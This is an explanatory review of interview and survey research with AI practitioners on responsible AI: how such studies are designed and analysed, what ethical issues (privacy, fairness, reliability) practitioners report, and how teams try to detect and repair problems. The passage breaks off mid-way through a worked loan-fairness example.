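# Responsible AI in practice: what interviews with AI and machine-learning practitioners reveal about ethical issues in projects

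## Who is interviewed, and how are the studies done?

Responsible AI is the effort to build and use artificial intelligence systems in line with ethical values such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Some companies employ people to do this full time. Many more people face ethical questions while doing other work, such as cleaning a dataset or planning a product launch. Since 2019, a growing number of researchers have interviewed both groups about their projects. Most of the systems they discuss use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Here, a practitioner is anyone who works on building, testing, managing or governing an AI system, including product managers and lawyers as well as engineers. An ethics worker is a practitioner whose job is to get other teams to deal with ethical concerns in their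 products.

### From principles to practitioners

Before the interviews, in the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of AI ethics principles, which are short public statements of the values that AI systems should respect. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing such principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. They sorted the contents into eleven values. No value appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The number of documents has since grown to more than 160, according to *Responsible AI* (2026).

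Those figures overstate how much the issuers agreed. Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers meant different things by the same word and disagreed about who had to act, and how. The phrase "responsible AI" was common, yet few issuers defined responsibility. Only three of the 84 documents were aimed at developers or designers in general, though another 24 were aimed at people within the issuer's own sphere, such as a company's employees.

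Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 of the major AI ethics guidelines and asked whether they changed what people built. His answer was "No, most often not," but he argued mainly from theory and remarked that almost nobody had yet written about how ethical goals get implemented. *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) also noted the lack of empirical studies. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, later acknowledged that they had catalogued tools for turning principles into design decisions on an untested assumption, that practitioners already knew about the ethical issues and wanted to act on them. They therefore asked practitioners whether this was true.

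By 2018, technical researchers had proposed many fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a model treats different groups of people. They were also packaging these into fairness toolkits, software that computes the metrics and offers ways to reduce differences between groups. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, thought that the available algorithms often shaped such tools more than product teams' needs did. They interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 teams at 10 major companies and then surveyed 267 respondents. They knew of only one earlier study that had asked people building these systems similar questions, and its interviewees worked in the public sector.

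Two terms come up constantly in this literature. The principle-practice gap is the reported difference between stated values and what happens in projects. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) were already reviewing explanations for it in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) took a more exact idea, decoupling, from the study of organisations. It means that a formal policy exists without shaping daily work, or that people follow the policy but it doesn't produce its intended outcome. Their example is a school principal who introduces a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it.

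### How an interview study is made

Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) describe each step of their study in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, which makes it a good example. They work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between February and April 2021, they interviewed 21 of its scientists and engineers about eight AI ethics principles published by the Australian Government.

The researchers began with convenience sampling, which means recruiting whoever is easy to reach. They put out a call for participants inside the agency, open to staff who said they worked with AI. They then used snowball sampling, in which earlier participants suggest later ones.

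Recruiting is much harder for researchers who want to talk to several companies. Holstein and colleagues searched the news for stories about biased products and wrote to the teams responsible. They also emailed contacts at more than 30 companies. Many of those contacts feared that their firm's name would leak to the press or that they would reveal trade secrets. Some distrusted researchers in general, having seen them benefit from criticising products from outside. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews. Some of those who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People who agree to be interviewed may well differ from those who refuse, and the researchers have no way to check. Personal networks still matter in the newest work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for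 combating human trafficking for *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026). They found six through professional connections, five through referrals from other interviewees and three through desk research.

Before any interview, an ethics committee normally has to approve the plan. At CSIRO the committee approved how the researchers would contact people, the interview questions and the rules for removing identifying details from transcripts, and each participant gave informed consent. Researchers who study private companies often promise more. Holstein and colleagues promised to destroy their recordings after transcription and to let interviewees review any quotation before publication. Ali and colleagues changed the names of people and employers. Even so, four of their 25 interviewees refused to be recorded because they saw a risk to their jobs, so the interviewer took notes. Do-Ngoc and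 Carmel refer to participants by letter and keep project details vague, because in a small field a job description can identify someone. Many of these people would not talk without such promises, but the promises also mean that a reader can rarely check an account against the product it concerns.

Nearly all the studies described here use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has prepared questions (the interview guide) but can follow up on what the participant says. Sanderson and colleagues sent each participant a summary of the eight principles beforehand and asked which three or four mattered most in their work. For each of these, they asked how it had come up, how the participant had dealt with it, and what tools or processes would help. At the end, they asked about ethical matters the principles did not cover.

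Holstein and colleagues chose not to define "fairness" unless someone requested a definition, and they asked about particular episodes in which a team had found a problem. They then had the interviewee imagine going back to that moment with a magical oracle that could answer any question, so that people could describe what they needed without limiting themselves to what they thought was possible. In their first round, when product managers recalled no fairness problems, the interviewer asked whether anything else surprising had ever happened with the product. Some then realised that they did have a relevant story.

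The interview guide influences the results. Someone who has just read a list of eight principles will mostly talk about those eight, so the number of interviewees who raised each one partly reflects the list.

Three interviewers with different research backgrounds conducted the CSIRO interviews together. The interviews lasted 22 to 59 minutes, with a median of 37. Other researchers report interviews of 20 to 90 minutes. Most record and transcribe their interviews, though Morley and colleagues worked from anonymised notes of their six interviews.

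The next step is thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts and group the labels, called codes, into themes. The technique is not specific to AI. *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, a study of dementia care in prisons, sets out a common six-step version: read the transcripts closely, code them, group the codes into possible themes, review those themes, define and name them, and write up the results.

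In an invented example, a data scientist says, "We knew it did worse for people over seventy. But the launch date was fixed, so we wrote it down and said we'd come back to it." A researcher might give this passage the codes "known weakness for one group", "fixed launch date" and "repair put off". Another transcript mentions a test that a team skipped before a trade fair, and a third mentions a privacy review that began only after release. The researcher may then group the codes about timing under a theme such as "release dates outrank ethical checks".

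Holstein and colleagues built their themes from the bottom up in this way. Sanderson and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, using the eight principles as headings and sorting the codes under them. In their scheme, the invented passage would probably go under fairness, with the deadline as a subtheme at most. The same words could therefore support a finding about schedules in one study and about fairness in the other, which matters when combining the studies' results. The three CSIRO interviewers checked the themes independently, which catches individual mistakes but not gaps in the headings they all used.

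Sanderson and colleagues kept interviewing until they judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews seem to add no new themes. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by Glaser and Strauss, who applied it to the categories of a theory under construction. Today the word usually just means that new interviews bring little new information. According to *Practical guidance to qualitative research. Part 3*, the research team usually judges jointly when this has happened, and often holds two or three more interviews to confirm it. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes the criticism that saturation is vague and inconsistently applied, but also reports that in a fairly uniform group most themes appear within 12 interviews. By that standard,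 21 interviews are comfortably enough for the staff of one science agency, though people working elsewhere, such as engineers at a bank, might have raised other themes.

### The research as a whole

The most complete review of these studies is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (August 2026), for which Deng, Balayn and colleagues collected 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for abstracts that combined a word like "interview" or "survey" with a word like "industry" and a topic such as "fairness" or "safety". In databases for other disciplines, the queries returned too much to read, so they looked at the first 300 results of each and then searched the journals where relevant papers had turned up. Finally, they checked the papers that cited their finds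 and the papers their finds cited, until nothing new appeared.

To be included in the review, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, involve human participants, concern AI in particular and include practitioners from industry. The last requirement excludes studies that cover only public-sector developers, although the distinction is not always clear, since the review draws on the CSIRO interviews, whose participants all worked for a government agency. Two of the nine reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole group then sorted the annotations into themes. The reviewers read everything without using generative AI.

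All nine had published studies that met the criteria, and three had worked on the Holstein study, so they know the field first-hand. Their search began from what they already knew, so it may lean towards their own research communities, although the database searches will have corrected some of that.

The field grew quickly, from 2 papers in the review for 2019 to 11 for 2020, 21 for 2022, 37 for 2023 and 49 for 2024, with another 21 from 2025 by the August cut-off. Interviews are the most common method in the counts from Deng and colleagues, and some papers used more than one method.

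| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

The average of 27 interviewees is best treated as rough. The reviewers also give a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of almost 26, and these three figures cannot all be right. The review also cites the study by Morley and colleagues, which had six interviewees, below that range.

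The bottom two rows of the table show that only three papers used contextual inquiry and two used controlled experiments. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people do their ordinary tasks at their workplace and asks about the work as it happens. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing, such as which tool a group gets, and compares the results. Because so few studies use these methods, most of what is known about responsible AI in companies is what practitioners have told researchers. These accounts are open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give interviewers answers that make the speaker or employer look good. Relying on them also makes cause and effect hard to establish. If interviewees credit a checklist with improving their product, there is usually no similar team without the checklist to compare them with.

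According to Deng and colleagues, the research often centres on machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user-experience researchers, who study how people use a product. Most participants work in the United States or Europe. Some studies also include product managers, and Holstein and colleagues spoke to several, along with chief executives and people who collect data. But Deng and colleagues found too little research on legal and compliance staff, senior executives and the people who buy AI systems for their organisations, all of whom help decide what gets built.

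Most of the studies also concern systems that predict or classify, such as a program that scores job applicants. Far fewer deal with generative models, which produce content such as text or images, and which one company usually trains and others build upon. Deng and colleagues say researchers should now study the companies developing the most advanced of these models in particular. Access is difficult but possible. Research scientists at such companies gave interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, on condition of anonymity, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study on a different subject.

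## Which ethical issues do practitioners meet in their projects?

Sanderson and colleagues counted what came up in their 21 CSIRO interviews from early 2021. According to a companion paper by Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, ten of the interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity (protection against pests and diseases) and five on land and water. More than half led a team or a group. The interviewees' projects included drones, genome analysis and software that helps people decide how to protect threatened species.

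The researchers went through the transcripts and recorded how many interviews touched on each of the Australian Government's eight principles.

| Principle | What it asks | Interviews (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | The system works dependably for its intended purpose throughout its life | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | People can find out when a system affects them, what it is doing and why | 18 |
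| Privacy protection and security | The system respects privacy rights and keeps data secure | 17 |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the outcomes, and humans can oversee the system | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental well-being | The system benefits individuals, society and the environment | 11 |
| Fairness | The system is inclusive and does not discriminate unfairly | 10 |
| Contestability | People whom the system significantly affects can challenge its use or output | 8 |
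| Human-centred values | The system respects human rights, diversity and autonomy | 3 |

These counts show how many interviews each principle came up in, not how many people chose it as most important. They add up to 99, or nearly five principles per interview, while each person picked only three or four as most important in their work. Someone who chose privacy and then mentioned that it made failures hard to trace could count towards accountability too. The counts also don't measure how much people talked about each principle. In the companion paper, the researchers call privacy and security the most discussed requirements, although reliability came up in two more interviews. With only 21 interviews, a gap of two means little.

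### What the problems looked like

Many reliability problems began with the data. In genomics, getting a single sample can be expensive and slow, and a model trained on too few examples can give "some really weird results" when given an unusual case. Training data may also differ from the conditions in which people use the system. One interviewee gave the example of a model that predicts disease risk from ten-year-old records. Risks have changed since then, so the developers would at least need to recalibrate the model on newer data and might have to rebuild it.

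The rules for drones required a human pilot to monitor the aircraft and be able to disengage its automatic mode at any time. One interviewee asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch and the system doesn't react, for instance because the communications link has failed. Other problems began only after delivery. One team built a system that made recommendations by criteria it had agreed with the client, but the client then decided on other grounds.

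Most participants discussed transparency and explainability in terms of explaining a system's decisions, and they often used the two words interchangeably. At the first stakeholder meeting for one medical system, people wanted to see the patient profiles behind the risk scores, and nobody asked how accurate the predictions were. The research itself was hard to make open for different reasons. Outsiders can't reproduce a result that depends on a client's proprietary data, and publishing code takes time and usually lowers its commercial value.

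Some interviewees did not think explanations mattered much. One needed them only until it was clear that the system worked most of the time. Another pointed out that people fly without understanding how aircraft work. That comparison seems weak, because passengers rely on other people having checked the aircraft, while a third interviewee noted that the AI in drones was unregulated at the time.

Whether a project could go ahead often depended on privacy. Research institutions hold genomic data that they will not release, so one interviewee favoured federated learning, in which each institution trains the shared model on its own computers and the raw data never leave. Some clients let researchers work only on the clients' own servers. Another interviewee raised access to data in early meetings with customers, because problems with access could end the project, and another chose data without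 privacy concerns. A team working on autonomous systems, which can accidentally film passers-by, checked its data by hand until "there was not a single frame with a person in it".

Projects with Indigenous communities raised questions that an ordinary privacy form would probably not include. An interviewee who worked on such projects said they had to ask whose country the data came from, whose knowledge the data contained, and whether the data showed sacred spaces or spaces reserved for men or women. The three interviews that touched on human-centred values dealt mainly with these projects. In other projects, one participant said, values are "often implicit".

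When interviewees discussed accountability, they often talked about evidence. Finding out why a system failed requires logs, old versions of the data and model, and some explanation of the output. Researchers also face the embarrassment of publishing a result that nobody else can reproduce.

Participants who discussed fairness often meant skewed data. If one group dominates a dataset, a team can discard some of that group's samples, but an interviewee called this "a very crude approach" because the discarded samples may contain subtle variation that the model needs. The team can instead give the other groups more weight, but then somebody has to choose the weights, even though the method is supposed to learn from the data alone. A team on another project found offensive terms in an old clinical vocabulary and asked for them to be updated. For some projects, the question of how to test for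 fairness hardly arose because the system made no decisions about people.

The clearest example of contestability was a medical system that flagged high-risk patients for review but let clinicians add patients it had not flagged. Challenging the assumptions behind a system is much harder. If an early choice about the data turns out to be wrong, a team often can't redo all the work with a different choice.

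When interviewees discussed well-being, they mentioned hopes, such as controlling invasive species that spread human disease, as well as problems. But two were uneasy about facial recognition or about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. One of them said that "everybody has a comfort line" and that this had nothing to do with privacy or fairness. Several interviewees noted that the principles give no guidance on where AI should and should not be used. This looks like a gap in the list, because a team could meet most of the eight principles while building something that some of its members think should not be built.

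### When principles conflict

Before most of these studies appeared, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that agreeing on principles is only a starting point and that attention should move to the tensions between them. The CSIRO interviewees described many such tensions. They repeatedly raised the one between privacy and accuracy, which one participant called "the real challenge that we are always dealing with".

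Suppose a hospital lets a team train a model to predict a disease, on condition that nobody can identify individual patients. An exact age combined with a postcode and a rare diagnosis could identify someone, so the team replaces exact ages with ten-year bands. If the true risk is 2% for patients aged 60 to 64 and 10% for those aged 65 to 69, and the two groups are the same size, the average risk in the merged band is 6%. Without other useful information, the model will predict a 6% risk for everyone in that band.

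If the clinic offers a scan to anyone above 8%, it will now invite nobody in their sixties, and the older patients in that group who should have a scan will miss it. If it lowers the threshold to 5%, it will invite them all, and half will have a scan they don't need. Five-year bands would solve the problem but would make patients easier to identify. A CSIRO interviewee made the same point more generally, saying that a team that can protect privacy without grouping the data preserves more of its original distribution.

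Another option is differential privacy, which usually means adding random error to the data or the calculations so that the result depends very little on any one person. This also reduces accuracy, especially for small groups, because an error of ten patients hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but ruins a count of 12. Federated learning avoids some of this loss, since each institution can train on its own data in full detail. It doesn't remove the privacy risk entirely, because an attacker can sometimes work out from a trained model whether a particular person's data went into it.

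Privacy can also make accountability harder. To find out who was responsible for a failure, an investigator may need information that the parties want to keep private. Sanderson and colleagues note that a client might agree to share only the outcome of a process, not its steps. That protects the client's secrets, but if the process fails, an outsider will know that it failed but not where. More logging would help the investigator, but it would also create more sensitive records to protect.

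In other cases the team had more control over the choice. One interviewee's team had sometimes picked a model it could explain over one that performed slightly better. Another interviewee described a conflict between reliability and fairness in medical research. Developers may restrict the data to one ethnic group, because less variation makes a pattern easier to find, and check only later whether the pattern holds for other groups. This may be a sensible first step, but it becomes a fairness problem if the later check never happens.

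In the companion paper, the researchers report that people in many of these cases simply chose one principle over another. They contrast this with a balanced trade-off, in which a group of stakeholders weighs the value and the risk together. Sometimes there is nothing to weigh, as when a hospital refuses to release its data. But in the invented example above, patients in their late sixties are worse off because of the ten-year bands, and a team that decides alone may never notice them.

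### A software company and the Swedish public sector

Three years after the CSIRO interviews, another study produced a quite different list of issues. For *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos (2024) interviewed 25 practitioners in June and July 2024. The practitioners worked on four AI projects at one large South American software company, and included testers, designers and project managers as well as developers and data scientists. They often addressed fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, but paid less attention to transparency and accountability. The researchers found no direct mention of privacy or security.

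Some of the problems were similar to those in the Australian interviews at CSIRO. One participant asked why the team was filming people who all looked alike when the model had to handle many kinds of people. Another complained that a machine had worked in testing but failed on the day of a presentation. Inclusiveness took a more practical form here than in the CSIRO interviews. For example, the company paid for sign-language classes so that a team could communicate better.

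The interview questions help explain why privacy concerns are missing. The interviewers asked how people identify bias, manage fairness and validate systems to prevent discrimination. They did not ask explicitly about responsible AI or its principles, and they acknowledge that this may have limited what they heard. Practitioners who spent half an hour answering questions about bias had little reason to bring up privacy measures such as encryption. The interviews are therefore poor evidence that these teams neglected privacy, though they are decent evidence of how the teams thought about bias.

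There are also smaller reasons for caution. The researchers used a generative model, GPT-4 Omni, to extract relevant passages from the transcripts, then checked a random 20% of the extracts. This check could catch wrong quotations in the sample but might not reveal passages the model had missed. The researchers also give no counts for each principle, so "less attention" could mean a small difference or a large one.

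For *Exploring tensions in Responsible AI in practice*, Figueras, Verhagen and Cerratto Pargman (2022) interviewed AI practitioners in Sweden who worked in or for public organisations. They asked how the practitioners interpreted and applied ethical principles, and found tensions in both. Figueras later wrote a doctoral thesis based on two case studies, with interviews and a focus group. According to its abstract in Stockholm University's *Thesis defence* (2025), people made sense of ethical questions through their role, their institution's demands and the technology's limits, rather than by directly applying abstract frameworks. Tensions were also useful because they exposed hidden assumptions and made people reconsider who was responsible for what.

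The tensions in the Swedish work reflect public-sector concerns. In an interview for Stockholm University's *AI is not always fair*, Figueras described practitioners discussing how to balance efficiency with fairness and how to make decisions transparent to the public. Figueras gave the example of a hypothetical system for awarding financial support, which might disadvantage people whose lives don't fit the patterns in the data. People who need benefits can't turn to a competing agency. One of the Swedish interviewees asked, "Should we even be doing this at all?", which is similar to the Australian remark about a comfort line.

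Figueras also described a case from an earlier job labelling data for an AI company. Testing showed that the system did not work properly for people with darker skin, because the model had learned only from images of light-skinned people. An engineer might call this a reliability problem, since the training data did not match the conditions of use, while someone else would call it discrimination, and both would be right. Classifying a few such cases differently could easily change the order of a table like the CSIRO one.

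### What the surveys add

Survey results also differ on which values practitioners care about most, even though surveys reach more people than interviews and put the same questions to everyone.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 175 AI practitioners in the United States, 743 people selected to match the US census, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They kept 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public after removing inattentive respondents. Respondents chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. Among the public, safety was the most common choice, at 76%, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The practitioners' choices were more spread out. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public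 did, and safety and performance less often.

The researchers then asked about cases where some of the values conflict, such as whether developers should collect more sensitive data if it would make the predictions more accurate. Most respondents put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. They disagreed most when performance conflicted with fairness, where practitioners leaned further towards fairness than the public did.

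These results do not establish that people who build AI care unusually strongly about fairness. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 had answered an open call on Twitter, and 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, against 26% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. On average, the practitioners also rated the values as less important than the public did.

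Transparency was the most endorsed principle in *AI Ethics*, a survey by Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022). Between September 2021 and April 2022, they collected 99 usable responses from practitioners and "lawmakers", a group that included lawyers, in 20 countries. Of the respondents, 77.8% endorsed transparency, 71.7% accountability and 69.7% privacy. When the researchers ranked 21 principles by the answers of 52 practitioners, fairness came near the bottom, but the differences were small. Accountability had 44 supporters, privacy 43 and fairness 39.

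In *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked 34 practitioners, 23 by questionnaire and 11 in interviews, which principles they had encountered most often in their projects. Twenty named privacy, 18 transparency, 17 security and 13 fairness. The researchers warn that practitioners may not always recognise a problem when they have one. Someone who has never compared a model's errors across groups could honestly report that fairness had not come up.

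Privacy ranks high in most of these studies but first in only one. It came third at CSIRO and in the survey by Khan and colleagues, and nobody at the South American company mentioned it directly. Fairness varies even more between studies. It was prominent at that company and among the American practitioners, but low on the list in the other surveys.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the variation comes from the kind of system. The best evidence is a survey by Jakesch and colleagues, who described four systems to their respondents in random order. When performance conflicted with fairness, respondents tended to favour performance for a system that predicts disease and one that recommends films, but fairness for a system that assesses loan applicants and one that matches advertisements to viewers. A CSIRO interviewee made a similar distinction, saying that a loan system must treat everyone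 alike, whereas medical research may have to exclude some people at the start. The kind of system probably also helps explain why fairness came up in fewer than half of the CSIRO interviews, since some models, such as one that forecasts the yield of a grass species, do not assess people.

Baldassarre and colleagues think privacy came first in their results because of the law. Organisations have to comply with privacy rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, while the researchers saw no equally clear and shared rules for fairness. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits their other results. Of the 34 participants, 27 agreed that avoiding legal violations was a reason to care about these principles, more than agreed with any other reason listed.

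The CSIRO interviews suggest how this might work day to day. Projects went through privacy impact assessments or an ethics committee, and when one team suspected that a client had missed a privacy requirement, it could ask a privacy officer. An engineer in such an organisation doesn't have to notice every privacy problem alone. Sanderson and colleagues describe no comparable routine for fairness, even though anti-discrimination law also applied to decisions made with AI. Whether people notice an issue may depend less on whether a law covers it than on whether that law has led to a form somebody has to fill in.

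The wording of the questions may explain the differences between studies as much as anything else. Baldassarre and colleagues offered only four principles, against CSIRO's eight, and left out accountability and reliability, so privacy had less competition. Jakesch and colleagues made people choose five values out of 12, while Khan and colleagues let them agree with as many as they liked. Even explainability, which came last among the practitioners in Khan's survey, had the support of 38 out of 52. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) examined how well practitioners understood AI ethics and what made it hard to apply. These results are hard to compare, because a practitioner can understand privacy very well, consider it less important than safety and still run into it every week.

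The labels used for ethical issues also affect how practitioners respond. Khan and colleagues listed transparency and explainability separately, and practitioners put one first and the other last. In the CSIRO study the two formed a single principle, and interviewees barely distinguished them. An interviewer could find out how much of the difference between the South American and Australian teams comes from the questions by showing the South Americans the CSIRO list and asking the Australians only about bias.

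## What do practitioners do once they notice an issue?

In their 2018 study of product teams, Holstein and colleagues often heard that serious fairness problems had come to light through customers' complaints or bad press. One software engineer said a team finds out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey that accompanied the interviews, 49% of the people asked said their team had found a possible fairness issue in its products. Of the rest, 80% suspected their team had missed issues.

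After noticing an issue, a team still has to find its cause, which may lie in how it defined the task, in the data, in the model or in the way people use the product. Some interviewees had wasted a lot of time on dead ends. Most of the detailed accounts of this search concern fairness.

### Framing the problem

Some issues begin at the start of a project, when the team turns a practical aim into something a model can predict. For *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) interviewed 22 practitioners with technical jobs in ten countries between June and August 2023. One described a presentation of a system that predicted which students would succeed, so that the university could advise them. An academic adviser walked out and slammed the door. The interviewee thought the system was well designed, but the adviser felt that its advice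 was not appropriate for a student, a disagreement that more testing would not have settled.

Practitioners seldom reconsider this first step. In the same study, 16 of the 22 practitioners concentrated on applying fairness metrics and often didn't ask whether machine learning suited the problem. Only three said they carefully considered the ethical implications of each modelling step. Practitioners usually built something that worked first and asked about fairness later. One lead data scientist had to shrink a model to run on basic phones, which made it less accurate, and fairness became "less of a priority".

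Software can also change the question a team asks. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners attempt a realistic task. All 11 had met fairness issues at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. They received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to help teachers decide who should get tutoring. Then, in an hour-long session, they thought aloud while trying two toolkits, Fairlearn (originally from Microsoft) and AI Fairness 360 (originally from IBM).

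Seven of the 11 participants set out to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. The switch discards information that a school with too few tutors needs, because a pupil one mark below the cut-off now gets the same label as a pupil who is failing badly. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine the type of problem.

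### Collecting and labelling data

In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 73% of teams that had tried to fix a fairness issue had collected more training data, which was the most common method. Yet most interviewees had no process for getting balanced data, and one engineer called the situation "almost like the wild west".

Sometimes a team knew what data it needed but couldn't get it. An engineer working on automated essay scoring wanted more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data. To find them, the company would normally have to pay people to score all the essays first. Another product recognised celebrities from some countries much better than those from others. A developer on that team couldn't just add pictures of Taiwanese celebrities, because nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

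The largest interview study of data work is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, for which Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020. The practitioners worked in areas such as health, farming and wildlife conservation, where mistakes can hurt people or animals. The researchers looked for what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes a chain of harmful effects later in the project. They found at least one cascade in 92% of the accounts and two or more in 45%, and they identified four kinds of trigger.

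| What triggered the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or messy physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject area | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

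Physical conditions cause problems because teams like to train models on clean data. In one project, the model would stop detecting traffic violations if wind or rain moved the camera slightly. Problems like this could take two or three years to appear, almost always after release. A few teams prepared for them by adding blurred or altered images to the training data.

Lack of subject knowledge caused a different sort of failure. A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers disputed the locations. Most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they might have crowded into some areas and left others open to poachers.

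Conflicting rewards usually involved the people who gather the data. Nurses, farmers and rangers often had to record it on top of their ordinary jobs. One health worker in India had stopped recording it carefully because the salary was the same either way. Eight of the 14 people in the African interviews described this trigger, compared with two of the 16 in the American ones. This may be because most of the American teams could start from existing datasets, while most of the African and Indian teams collected their own. The size of the difference is uncertain because the groups were so small.

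The 92% figure shows that data cascades were routine for these 53 people, but it can't be applied to, say, online shops, because the researchers chose fields where data are scarce. They also developed the idea of a data cascade from these same interviews, and the category includes wasted work as well as harm to the public.

Labels can be wrong too, even when people assign them carefully. An Indian practitioner working on credit assessment estimated that insurers had decided 10–15% of past claims wrongly, and a model trained on those decisions learns the mistakes. The essay-scoring team suspected that its human markers were influenced by things that should not matter. One of its engineers proposed rewriting an essay in another group's style without changing the content, then mixing it in with the other essays to see whether the score changed, but the team had no tool that could do the rewriting.

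### Repairing the model

Practitioners who can't change how data are collected try to correct the data afterwards. Eight interviewees in the study by Mothilal and colleagues had worked on government projects where they had little control over the data, which arrived on a secure server. One public-health engineer described changing the labels on some patients' records, or giving some records more weight, without knowing whether this was justified: "We mostly do it for statistical convenience." Another practitioner pointed out that a second company could correct the same data differently and get different results.

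Nine interviewees said the usual approach was to try many methods and keep the one that gave the least biased result and fitted their preconceptions. Choosing a method this way makes the final figure look better than it should.

Some teams interviewed by Holstein and colleagues changed the product instead of the model. An image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". The captions became less informative, but they stopped repeating the stereotype. Forty percent of the survey respondents said they had tried such designs, which limit the damage when a model is wrong.

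Narrow fixes can cause new problems. Several teams blocked particular outputs or questions, which sometimes harmed other groups. Users may also dislike a fix. When a search company experimented with its image results for "CEO", which mostly showed white men, many users in its tests thought that changing the results was unethical manipulation.

Getting more data is often slow and uncertain as well. A product manager described estimating how much data a team needed as "hope and trial and error". A developer on the same team said that the estimates were often wrong and that it could take two weeks to find out.

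### Testing for fairness

An average score can hide poor results for a small group. If a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right for nine-tenths of its users and 65% for the rest, its average is still 92%. The standard remedy is a disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied how teams plan a fairness assessment. They worked with 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies, interviewing a manager from each team and then holding two 90-minute workshops with its members. Only seven teams completed both workshops. The researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none did.

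Most teams had no standard measure of performance. A team whose product suggested the next words in a text normally counted how often people accepted the suggestions, but a manager objected that "usage is not a success metric". People might accept a suggestion that doesn't say quite what they mean. On a fraud-detection project, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model and the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients. The business side largely won the argument, which "came close to becoming a literal fight". The people whose payments the system might wrongly flag took no part in the discussion.

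The teams then had to choose which groups to compare. They wanted to consult affected people and experts but usually had no way to, so they relied on their own experience. When they couldn't test every group, they considered how severe the harm might be, how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity would be and which customers mattered most. Choosing what is easy can lead a team to prioritize groups that need less help. One team mentioned British English because it could quickly improve results for those speakers, although they are unlikely to be among the worst served.

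The last difficulty was getting data. To compare groups, a team must know which group each person belongs to, and privacy rules often prevent it from finding out. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues to volunteer personal details, but one participant noted that this would yield data from "people who type like us, talk like us".

Holstein and colleagues had already heard about similar workarounds. One hiring company built a tool that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Schools could provide figures for all their pupils, but perhaps only the gifted pupils used the product. Makers of chatbots and search engines had another problem. Many published metrics concern who receives a loan or a job, but these products may offend people without refusing them anything.

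### A loan example

Even with complete data, fairness metrics can contradict each other. Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 200 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Approved | 100 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 90 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 25% |
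| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
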